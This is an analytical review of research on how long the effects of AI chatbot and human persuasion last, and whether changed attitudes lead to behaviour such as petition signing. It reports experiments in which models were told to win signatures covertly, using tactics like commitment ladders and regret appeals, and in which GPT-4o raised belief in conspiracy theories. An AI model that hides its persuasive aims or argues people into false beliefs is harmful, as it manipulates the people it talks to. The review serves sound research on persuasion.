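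Lin and colleagues used each person's change right after the chat to predict the same person's change a month later. For each point that people had moved at first, they were still about 0.34 points away from where they began. This is usually summarized as a third of the effect persisting, although the figure doesn't come from comparing the two groups at follow-up. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* treats it as an answer to critics who thought that the initial shifts were volatile and wouldn't matter.

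This method can show a lasting effect even when the chat had none. Suppose a voter's settled view is 50, but she answers the first question carelessly and marks 45. After the chat she marks 50, and a month later she marks 50 again. She seems to have moved 5 points and kept them all. The researchers adjust for people's first answers, but the problem remains because the second answer still carries information about her settled view that the first one lacked. They consider distortion very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two answers, but that short gap only rules out most outside events and doesn't rule out a careless first answer.

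Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, an amount that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that the direct comparison has too little statistical power. In their simulations, it detected a real lasting effect only 41% of the time. That is a fair defense, but the size of the lasting effect is still unknown. The results for stated vote choice were also mixed. A month later, people who had talked with the pro-Harris bot were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the pro-Trump bot had no detectable effect on intentions to vote for Trump.

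If everyone who dropped out had lost the whole effect, the estimated share of the effect that lasted would fall from about a third to a quarter. Even a third of a two-to-four-point shift is only about one point. A referee also pointed out in the published reviews of the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that the researchers had not measured real behavior such as turnout or donations.

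### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known claim that AI can make lasting changes to people's beliefs concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a group who talked with the AI about something unrelated. Two months later, the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded.

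That is far better retention than in the experiments on policy attitudes, perhaps because the questions were different. Whether the government hid evidence of a plot is a matter of fact, and someone who believes it for three reasons may have little left to support that belief once the AI has answered them all. Opinions about raising a tax depend on what people value, so one good argument leaves many other considerations in place. The AI also knew each person's reasons before it began. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

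The result still relies on self-reported belief. A participant who felt foolish about a theory after the chat might have kept giving the same research team a lower rating without believing the theory any less.

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, so the AI's persuasiveness here didn't depend on its claims being true. A further conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. The two-month result for debunking doesn't establish how long a newly planted conspiracy belief would last if nobody corrected it, because people may encounter more evidence against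 a false belief than against a true one in that time.

### Moral judgments, humility and kidney markets

Smaller experiments report higher retention than the large studies of policy attitudes, but the two groups measure different things. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o and judged it again. One version argued from moral rules (deontology), and the other from whatever would produce the most well-being (utilitarianism). Two weeks after that, people judged the dilemmas alone again.

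The researchers scored people's answers separately for rule-based and utilitarian thinking. Right after the discussions, people who had talked with the rule-based AI scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53, or 59% of its original size. On utilitarian thinking, the other group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher right after the discussions and 0.73 higher two weeks later, so 74% of that gap remained.

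Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of deep internalization. But participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the AI. Someone could remember deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice one person in a particular story and give the same answer again, without any change in how they think about morality. The researchers chose a two-week gap partly to limit such memory effects, but new dilemmas at the follow-up would have been a better test of internalization. The experiment also had no group without a morally programmed AI, so it measures how far the two groups moved apart but can't separate each AI's effect from the effect of going through the dilemmas repeatedly.

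*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports an effect that did not fade over two weeks. Half of the 400 participants had a structured conversation in which an AI taught them about intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs might be wrong, then asked them to apply the idea and come up with examples from their own lives. The other half talked about something unrelated for the same time. The lesson raised humility by 0.19 points on a seven-point questionnaire relative to the control group, and the effect was still 0.19 points fourteen days later.

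The effect was so small that the finding of "no fading" is imprecise. The 95% interval for the change over the two weeks runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of the same size, so participants could have kept anywhere from half to one and a half times the original effect. They also rated their own humility after an AI had explained why humility is valuable, so they could have learned to give humbler answers and still be just as stubborn in their next argument about politics. And the conversation was closer to a lesson than to persuasion, since it didn't push anyone toward a position on a disputed question.

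The University of Waterloo thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) used several surveys to track how GPT-3.5's arguments about legal kidney markets and free trade affected people's attitudes over time. The arguments were utilitarian, rule-based, emotional or narrative. All four kinds changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but the combined effect of all the arguments was still detectable at eighteen weeks.

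The thesis found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between the kinds of argument, so this doesn't show that only stories have lasting effects. One kind of argument can pass a significance test while another just misses it, even when the two hardly differ. The eighteen-week result for all arguments combined is more informative. It suggests that even a model that is weak by current standards can have some effect that lasts about four months.

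### Fading slows down

The table orders these results by delay. The units differ, so only the retention figures are comparable, and even those come from very different kinds of change. Lyu and colleagues' figures are for the gap between their two groups.

| Study | People | Delay | Immediate effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten, humility | 400 | 2 weeks | 0.19 on a 7-point scale | about 100% |
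| Lyu and colleagues, rule-based thinking | 124 | 2 weeks | 0.90 standard deviations | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues, utilitarian thinking | 124 | 2 weeks | 0.98 standard deviations | 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o conversations | part of 29,560 | 1 month | 8.8 and 9.0 pp | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o message | part of 29,560 | 1 month | 6.1 pp | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | over 2,300 | over 1 month | about 2–4 points | 26–34% |
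| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 2 months | belief down about 20% | about 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on donations | 2,888 | 4.5 months | 21.3 pp | none detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on attitudes | 2,782 | 5–10 months | 12.9 pp | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 2,782 | 5–10 months | 7.3 pp | 5% |

Suppose that 40% of an effect on policy attitudes survived each month, which is roughly what happened in the first month after the GPT-4o conversations. AI's effect of 12.9 points would then shrink to 0.13 points after five months and about a thousandth of a point after ten. The researchers measured 1.9 points, and the bottom of their confidence interval was 0.4.

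The opposite calculation also fails. For 14% to remain after ten months at a constant rate, 82% would have to remain from each month to the next, which is about twice what the earlier experiment found after one month.

The two results are consistent if the effect fades more slowly over time, as it seemed to do after op-eds. For example, if 60% of the effect disappears in the first month and the remaining 40% then halves every six months, 14% is left at ten months (0.4 × 0.5^(9/6)). Many other curves would also fit the two results.

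The two points also come from different experiments. The later experiment used newer models, which all relied on facts and evidence, while GPT-4o in the earlier one used a mix of eight strategies. The later conversations lasted 14 minutes instead of nine, and debaters had picked the issues. 80% of the later experiment's effect may have remained after a month, in which case a constant rate of decay would fit both points. Researchers would have to survey the same people after one month and again after ten to find out.

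### Why some of these effects fade less

The GPT-4o experiment randomly assigned people to have a conversation or read a message. The conversation had a bigger effect on the day, but the message kept a larger share of its effect, so taking part doesn't seem to have made the change last. The Waterloo thesis takes the view that people remember a change better if they took part in making it, as they do in a conversation by stating their view, hearing a reply and answering it. It found that people with a vivid memory of the chat had changed more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This is weaker evidence, because people who found the chat convincing may remember it vividly for that reason.

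Another is that AI systems mostly persuade with information, which tended to outlast framing in Coppock's experiments. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, the bot for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre immediately gained him about 7 points in stated vote choice when it could use facts, and about 2.5 when the researchers told it not to. Making many claims clearly helps AI win agreement during a conversation, but people may forget most of them, and none of these studies tested whether conversations with more claims keep a larger share of their effect over time.

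The topic probably explains much of the difference in how long the effects of AI conversations and campaign ads lasted, because most of the conversations were about policies that get much less attention than candidates do. When AI argued about Trump and Harris, the direct estimate of how much of the effect remained was too imprecise to rule out fading as steep as after presidential ads. The results for policies look much like those for op-eds written without a language model.

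## Does stated agreement lead to action?

The woman in the tram example could keep her new rating of 54 for a year and never sign the petition. A persuader who needs people to act therefore has to know how often a change in stated agreement leads to a change in behavior.

People who say they plan to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior across many kinds of behavior, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the variation in behavior (0.53²). But this figure includes people who meant to act all along. A resident who has wanted a tram for twenty years and signs the petition strengthens the correlation, though nobody persuaded her. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, warn that how well a factor predicts behavior doesn't show how much changing that factor would change behavior.

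*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines the results of 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. If both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the behavior than only about 64%.

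Behavior changed about half as much as intention, even though Webb and Sheeran had excluded every experiment that failed to change intentions. The effect of intention on behavior may be even smaller, because some treatments could have changed behavior in another way, such as by teaching a skill. Behavior also changed less when intention and behavior were measured more than about 11 weeks apart, when the behavior was partly a habit, and when people had little control over it.

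### Changing beliefs does little on average

Intentions are close to action, but AI persuasion experiments usually measure something further from it, such as agreement with a policy. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) combines meta-analyses from health, the environment, work and other fields to compare the effects of interventions that target different causes of behavior. It separates general attitudes, such as what someone thinks of cars, from behavioral attitudes, such as what they think of driving to work.

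| Average effect on behavior | What the intervention targets |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Knowledge, general skills, general attitudes, beliefs, legal sanctions, trust in institutions |
| Small | Emotions, behavioral skills, behavioral attitudes, social norms, reminders, material incentives |
| Medium | Habits, social support |
| Large | Access, meaning how easy the behavior is to carry out |

In an unpublished meta-analysis that Albarracín and colleagues cite, giving people information barely changed vaccination (an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no effect). Providing transport or opening sites close to people doubled vaccination.

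The review's "negligible" label applies to any odds ratio below 1.44, which includes effects that can matter in practice. If 30% of people would act anyway, an odds ratio of 1.4 raises that to 37.5%, a gain that would delight most political campaigns. The review also sorts interventions by what their designers meant to change, without checking whether they changed it. A leaflet meant to change beliefs counts as a belief intervention even if nobody believed it, so beliefs may rank low partly because they are hard to change.

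One example in the review avoids this problem. Some school programs try to convince students that they can improve their abilities. In the experiments that did change this belief, the effect on academic performance was still only 0.04 standard deviations.

General attitudes predict behavior fairly well, and Albarracín and colleagues suggest that this is because people often base their stated attitudes on what they already do. Someone who already recycles says that recycling is good because it would be odd to say anything else. Persuading her neighbor to say the same thing doesn't mean he will start recycling.

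### Getting people to sign real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI persuasion changed what people did. From the earlier evidence, we might have expected an AI system that moves attitudes by a few points to have almost no effect on action.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had instructed the model to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group instead chatted about a neutral topic, such as antibiotics or recycling. Afterward, everyone could open a page with the petition.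 To count as having signed, they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and click the button.

AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second used prompts designed to produce action, but these probably don't explain the whole increase, because the effect of a prompt used in both experiments also rose, from about 12 points to 16. The models and some of the petitions had changed too.

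In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point increase in signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations. Behavior therefore changed more than twice as much as attitudes, whereas Webb and Sheeran found that it changed about half as much as intentions. A researcher who had only asked people whether they supported the petition would have badly underestimated how many signatures the AI could collect.

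Part of the reason may be that a pop-up showed everyone the petition, including the control group, so nobody had to remember it or look for it later. The experiments therefore measure what a conversation adds when signing is already about as easy as it can be.

### Eight ways to ask

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models one of eight strategies:

- describe suffering or injustice vividly, to make the person feel that they must act
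- help the person make an if-then plan for when and how to sign
- tell them that they are someone who acts on their values
- lead them through a series of small commitments, from shared values to a pledge
- ask them to imagine regretting that they did nothing
- give facts and evidence about the issue
- give evidence about what one person's action achieves
- choose freely among all of these.

Every strategy raised signing substantially. Free choice raised it most, by 23.7 points, followed by if-then plans at 21.2, small commitments at 20.6, and facts about the issue at 16.2. Facts were, however, among the best strategies for changing attitudes. This is consistent with earlier work by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which information was the most effective way to change policy opinions.

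The strategies differed much more in their effects on attitudes. The weakest raised support for the petition by 0.02 standard deviations and the strongest by 0.25. So at least one strategy got many people to sign while hardly changing what they thought of the petition.

The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they learned more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. The correlations in the second experiment were nearly the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

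### How strong is the evidence that attitudes and signing are unrelated?

If people sign the petition because the AI has won them over, the conditions that win over more people should also collect more signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attitude change and behavior change as "uncorrelated".

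That is stronger than the data allow, because the correlations rest on 15 and 8 points. What matters for their precision is the number of conditions, and the thousands of participants help only by making each point more accurate. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to z = artanh(r), go 1.96/√(n − 3) in each direction, and convert back:

| | Conditions | Correlation | 95% interval |
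|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.4 would make attitude change a useful guide to signing, and it fits both experiments comfortably.

Noise in the measurements also pulls correlations toward zero. If only some of the variation between conditions is real, the correlation we should expect to observe is

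r(observed) = r(true) × √(real share of variation in attitudes × real share of variation in signing)

The first experiment had roughly 430 people in each condition, so chance would shift a condition's signing rate by about 2 points. If the true effects also varied by about 2 points, half the variation in signing rates would be noise. Even with perfectly measured attitudes, a true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.57, which is only just outside the interval.

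Noise is a less plausible explanation for the low correlation in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. The researchers' test for differences in signing gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 from chance alone. This suggests that roughly 70% of the variation between strategies was real. Correcting for the noise in signing would raise the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.22. The main problem is that the experiment had only eight strategies.

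Comparing facts with all the other strategies gives better evidence than either correlation, because it uses all the participants. In the second experiment, signing was about 4 points lower with facts about the issue than with the other strategies, with a standard error of at most 1.7. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers had preregistered the test. But in the first experiment, facts did about as well as the other prompts (12 points against 13), so the evidence that facts produce fewer signatures comes from one experiment. In both experiments, the advantage facts had in changing attitudes didn't carry over to signing.

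### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

In *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, Albarracín and Zhou propose one explanation, which is that content works best when it bears directly on what it is meant to change, at least among people who don't already hold a conflicting view. Evidence about nuclear weapons can help people judge whether the weapons are dangerous, but people learn what to do in the next two minutes from recommendations, plans and practice. This is still mostly a hypothesis, because few experiments compare these approaches directly.

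Another explanation is that the AI changed some people's attitudes and other people's behavior. Attitudes moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization.

Suppose the AI talks about the tram with our resident and her neighbor. Her rating rises from 40 to 54, but she doesn't sign the petition because she is still lukewarm and doesn't give her email address to causes she feels that way about. Her neighbor's rating rises from 85 to 86, and he signs because he has always liked the idea and nobody had asked him before. The average rating rises by 7.5 points and the petition gains a signature, but the signature came from the man whose opinion barely changed. A more informative chat might raise her rating to 60 without gaining any more signatures,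 while a pushier one might get three more people like him to sign without changing the average rating.

In this example, attitudes strongly affect behavior, since nobody signs unless they like the tram. But a change in attitude leads to a signature only if it makes an unwilling person willing to sign, and most changes of this size don't.

However, the group whose attitudes moved included people who were neutral or mildly in favor as well as opponents, because the researchers counted someone as a prior supporter only if they had chosen 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. This analysis was also exploratory. People who start at 7 have no room to move up, which could make their attitudes look fixed, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern.

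The strategy may also have mattered less than the request. Every model had instructions to get a signature, and every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. Most of the effect could therefore come from what the conversations had in common, which was several minutes of friendly attention to one cause followed by a chance to sign. Some people may have signed because refusing felt awkward, which would be close to compliance in Kelman's sense. Their signatures look the same as any others, but researchers could tell them apart by emailing the signers a month later and seeing who unsubscribes.

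### O'Keefe's opposite conclusion

Advertisers and health campaigns have long assumed that a message that does better in a survey will also do more to change behavior. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, tested this assumption with 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. Within each study, he compared how much the choice of version affected attitudes, intentions and behavior. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" across all three, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. He concluded that designers can pretest messages by asking people what they intend to do.

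This body of evidence is much larger than two experiments on petitions, and some newer results agree with it. In *The persuasive impact of attitudinal, behavioral, and combined message statements*, Zhou and Albarracín showed people six kinds of social media post about products. Posts that combined an opinion with an action ("The car was good, and I bought it") had the most influence on both attitudes and intentions. In the averages from their first experiment, the effects on attitudes and intentions correlate at about 0.96 across the six kinds of post. Participants didn't have to buy anything, so this shows only that two kinds of survey answer move together.

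Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured actual donations as well as ratings. In two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total, posts by GPT-4.5 asking for donations to cancer charities were rated more persuasive than posts by human writers, got more favorable reactions, and raised slightly more money. Choosing the kind of writer with the higher ratings would therefore also have raised more money. But participants had only ten cents to give, and with just two kinds of writer, the ratings and donations had a fair chance of agreeing by luck.

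O'Keefe and Hackenburg and colleagues may both be right, partly because they measure agreement between outcomes differently. O'Keefe compared the size of effects. Changing one feature of a message usually makes little difference to how persuasive it is, so its effects on attitudes and behavior can both be near zero, and therefore similar, even if they are unrelated. The correlation in the petition experiments is a harder test, of whether the conditions that do better on one outcome also do better on the other.

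The messages also differed. O'Keefe compared different ways of writing a message, whereas some of the petition strategies were meant to get people to act without first changing their minds. If-then plans and small commitments are useful because many people already agree with a cause but do nothing about it. When persuaders can use methods like these, there is less reason to expect attitudes and behavior to rise together.

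The most important difference may be the question. Support for a petition is close to what Albarracín and colleagues call a general attitude. "Do you intend to sign this today?" is about the act itself, and O'Keefe found that questions about intentions predict behavior best. The published correlations from the petition experiments don't include intentions, so they don't contradict that part of his result. A developer who wanted an AI system to collect signatures could probably get a decent immediate measure by asking about signing, and a poor one by asking about agreement. (Asking people how persuasive they find a message is different again.)

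On present evidence, O'Keefe's result is a good reason to trust attitude scores when choosing between two drafts of the same leaflet. I would give it much less weight when choosing between different kinds of persuasion, such as a fact sheet and a chatbot that asks for a pledge, which is the sort of choice the petition experiments tested.

### Climate messages and planting trees

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Participants could then do a dull task to have real trees planted. The task was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished, up to eight, paid for one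 tree.

| Outcome | Best intervention | Effect | Did it increase tree planting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points out of 100 | No, it reduced it |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points out of 100 | No, it reduced it |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1 pp | No, it reduced it |

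No intervention increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it. Those four included the most effective intervention on each of the other three outcomes, so choosing an intervention by any of these easier measures would apparently have led to fewer trees than doing nothing.

Fatigue may explain some of this. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had spent ten minutes writing a letter may have had less patience left for checking numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the best-performing interventions in the table were not among them, and some interventions still had negative effects. The adjustment was also exploratory. How long someone spends on a task depends partly on how much they care about it, so the adjustment can't fully separate tiredness from a lack of motivation.

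*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results. It tested how 17 interventions affected public, political and financial advocacy for climate action among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective intervention described successful campaigns, told people that taking part would make them happier, and had them write about such experiences. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Its content is about acting, so the result fits Albarracín and Zhou's proposal.

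Messages can therefore raise some kinds of climate action. But the public outcomes included commitments to share information and attend events, which are only statements of intent. Webb and Sheeran's results suggest that the effect on attendance would be smaller than the effect on commitments.

### What about actions that cost more?

Signing an online petition takes about a minute and costs a name, an email address and some unwanted newsletters. The first petition experiment also measured a few other actions:

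| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | A minute and an email address | +12.8 pp |
| Leave money raised in the study with the petition's sponsor instead of switching it to another charity | None | +11.3 pp |
| Donate from a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | The money given | +£0.08, or 4.9% of the bonus |
| Click up to 100 times to raise money for the sponsor | Tedium | +2.3 clicks |

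The effects on the two actions that required a sacrifice look small. The 2.3 extra clicks raised about seven pence, at three pence a click, and that effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. These results don't necessarily mean that AI's influence disappears as soon as people have to give something up.

But the models were told to get signatures, not donations or clicks. In the study with professional canvassers, the AI asked for donations directly and raised giving by 21 pence out of £1. So a direct request can get people to give small amounts of money, and the table doesn't show whether the results depend on how demanding an action is or on whether anyone asked for it. People may also give away a bonus they have just received in a study more easily than money from their own bank account.

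For more demanding behavior, most of the evidence comes from older interventions without AI. Information barely changes whether people get vaccinated, which takes an afternoon and leaves them with a sore arm. According to the National Cancer Institute, people who say they will get a colonoscopy may not take into account how anxious they will be when the time comes. Someone can sincerely agree to do something unpleasant at the end of a chat and still not do it, because they agreed before they had to face the unpleasant part.

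Many demanding acts also have to be repeated. A person signs a petition once, while the persuader is still on the screen, but following a diet requires a new decision at every meal, usually with no persuader around. Habits and social support can help, and both rank above beliefs and attitudes in Albarracín and colleagues' review, but a seven-minute conversation provides little of either. An AI system that someone talks to every day could provide more, for example by sending reminders or praising them for keeping to the plan.

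Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains untested whether their effects extend to higher-stakes behavior such as vaccination, news consumption or dieting. Many people already want to do even these things, or at least wish they did. Petition signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, so we can infer little from this result about whether a conversation can get people to do something demanding that they opposed at the start.

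## When does a brief influence become a lasting change?

Most of a persuasive effect usually fades, but part of it can last for months, and researchers have three main explanations for why. The woman in the tram example might keep her new view because she thought hard about the arguments during the chat. She might sign the petition on the spot and then come to see herself as a supporter of the tram. Or she might join the campaign's mailing list and keep reading about the tram every week, long after she has forgotten the chat.

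### Careful thought

The best-known account of how thinking affects persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message and relating it to what one already knows. When people are able and motivated to do this, they take the "central route" and judge the arguments, though sometimes with bias. Otherwise, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

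According to the model, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better. If the woman has worked out what the tram would mean for her trip to work and her visits to the hospital, either trip can remind her why she supports it. She would have no such reminder in her daily life if she had only liked the assistant's confident tone.

In a well-known 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a demanding final exam, either the next year or in ten years. The students heard strong or weak arguments for the exam, which came from either an expert commission or a high school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mostly to the strength of the arguments, and the others responded mostly to the source. This supports the distinction between the routes, but the researchers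 measured attitudes right away, so the experiment doesn't show which attitudes last.

In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty showed an advertisement to people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The two groups were about equally persuaded at first, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of the change. Chong and Druckman found a similar pattern after three weeks in their experiment on urban growth. However, people who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or more interest in the topic, and researchers can't randomly assign personality to rule out those explanations.

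Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, cited in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction that strong arguments help more when people think harder. That result does little to settle how long attitudes last. Critics also say the model is too flexible to refute. For instance, it allows a good mood to work as a simple cue in listeners who think little, and to serve as evidence or slant the reasoning in those who think more.

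Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is only one route to persuasion. On their view, "an expert says so" and "it would halve your trip to work" are both evidence, and people process both in the same way. They say the two looked different in experiments because cues like the speaker's expertise were usually short and easy to process, while the arguments were long and hard. Their view is compatible with a link between effort and persistence, but it implies that someone could form a lasting opinion by thinking hard about who is speaking, without examining the arguments.

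### Deep canvassing

Some of the best evidence that one conversation can have a lasting effect comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen to voters without judging them and exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where activists feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people. The conversations took about ten minutes, and a control group talked about recycling instead.

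The surveys came by email and appeared to be part of an unrelated university study with dozens of other questions, so voters had little reason to give answers just to please the canvasser. Of the 501 voters who had come to the door, 385 answered the last survey three months later. Treated voters were more accepting of transgender people in all four surveys, by about 10 points on a scale of warmth toward the group.

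In the two surveys before the six-week one, treated voters were no more supportive of the law than the control group. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition starting with the six-week survey. Treated voters' support was 0.36 points higher than the control group's on a seven-point scale at six weeks and 0.30 points higher at three months. The researchers showed everyone an attack ad at six weeks. It lowered support in both groups but didn't change the gap between them, and its effect had disappeared by three months.

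An independent replication would have been especially valuable here, because *Science* had retracted an earlier article on the same organization's canvassing about same-sex marriage. Instead, the same two researchers ran a larger set of experiments. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three of them, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

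| Conversation | Policy views, 1 week | Policy views, last survey | Prejudice, 1 week | Prejudice, last survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized immigrants, stories and arguments | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1 month |
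| Transgender people, stories by phone | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 month |

These effects barely fade, but they are small. In the immigration experiment, the control group strongly supported 29% of the inclusive policies and the treated group 33%. These averages include people who opened the door but refused to talk. Among people who began the conversation, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.08.

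The table also doesn't show retention in the sense used so far, because the first survey in the immigration experiment began four days after the conversation. If half the effect had disappeared overnight, the survey would have missed the drop. The experiments establish that part of the effect lasts, but not that deep canvassing retains a larger share of its effect than other persuasion does. The effect remaining after the AI conversations about UK policies may be about as large as the one remaining after deep canvassing. If answers on that 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 1.9 points left after five to ten months equal 0.06 standard deviations.

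Another group in the immigration experiment had conversations that included the same arguments but no exchange of stories. These conversations had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. They were also shorter, at 5 minutes instead of 11, so length could explain part of the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because longer conversations didn't work better in their next experiment.

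The Miami conversations were designed to make voters think actively, but Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that they can't tell whether this made the effect last. Later results make that explanation less likely. Having people watch and discuss a video about a stranger worked about as well as having them also tell their own story, although the comparison is imprecise. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separate three uses of stories and find support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Listening to a story probably takes less effort than finding a parallel in one's own life. The researchers think stories work because people argue back less, which is nearly the opposite of careful scrutiny.

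A chatbot can use a similar method. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) had some participants play a refugee in a conversation with an AI, making choices and describing their feelings as they left home or reached a border. The experiment with a two-week follow-up had 554 participants in the UK. The role-play raised support for refugees by 7.7 points out of 100 at first and 5.9 points two weeks later, but the uncertainty interval for the later estimate, −0.2 to 12.1, includes zero. Correcting people's factual misconceptions had no detectable effect at either time.

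This fits the canvassing results, in which stories did more than arguments. But the role-play ran for twelve rounds and the factual conversation for six. The follow-up results are also too imprecise to show that the effect lasted. People's general impressions of refugees, such as how trustworthy they seemed, didn't detectably change.

### Does acting first change what people believe?

Persuaders usually try to change a person's mind and hope that action follows. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, actions can also change minds. People feel uncomfortable when they notice that they have acted against their own views. They can't undo the act, but they can relieve the discomfort by changing the view.

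In the standard test, called induced compliance, a researcher gets students to write an essay in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher tells some students they are free to refuse and simply instructs the others to write. According to the usual version of the theory, the students who felt free should change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote. Kelman's experiment with comic books seemed to show something similar, since the students under less pressure changed more.

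Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran this test with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They based it on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group. In the replication, students who were free to refuse became no more favorable than those who weren't (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). The students had noticed the difference in freedom, so a failure to convey it doesn't explain the result.

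Students who wrote an essay arguing for the unpopular policy moved toward it by about 0.3 standard deviations more than students who wrote about something else. They still opposed it on average, scoring about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 9.

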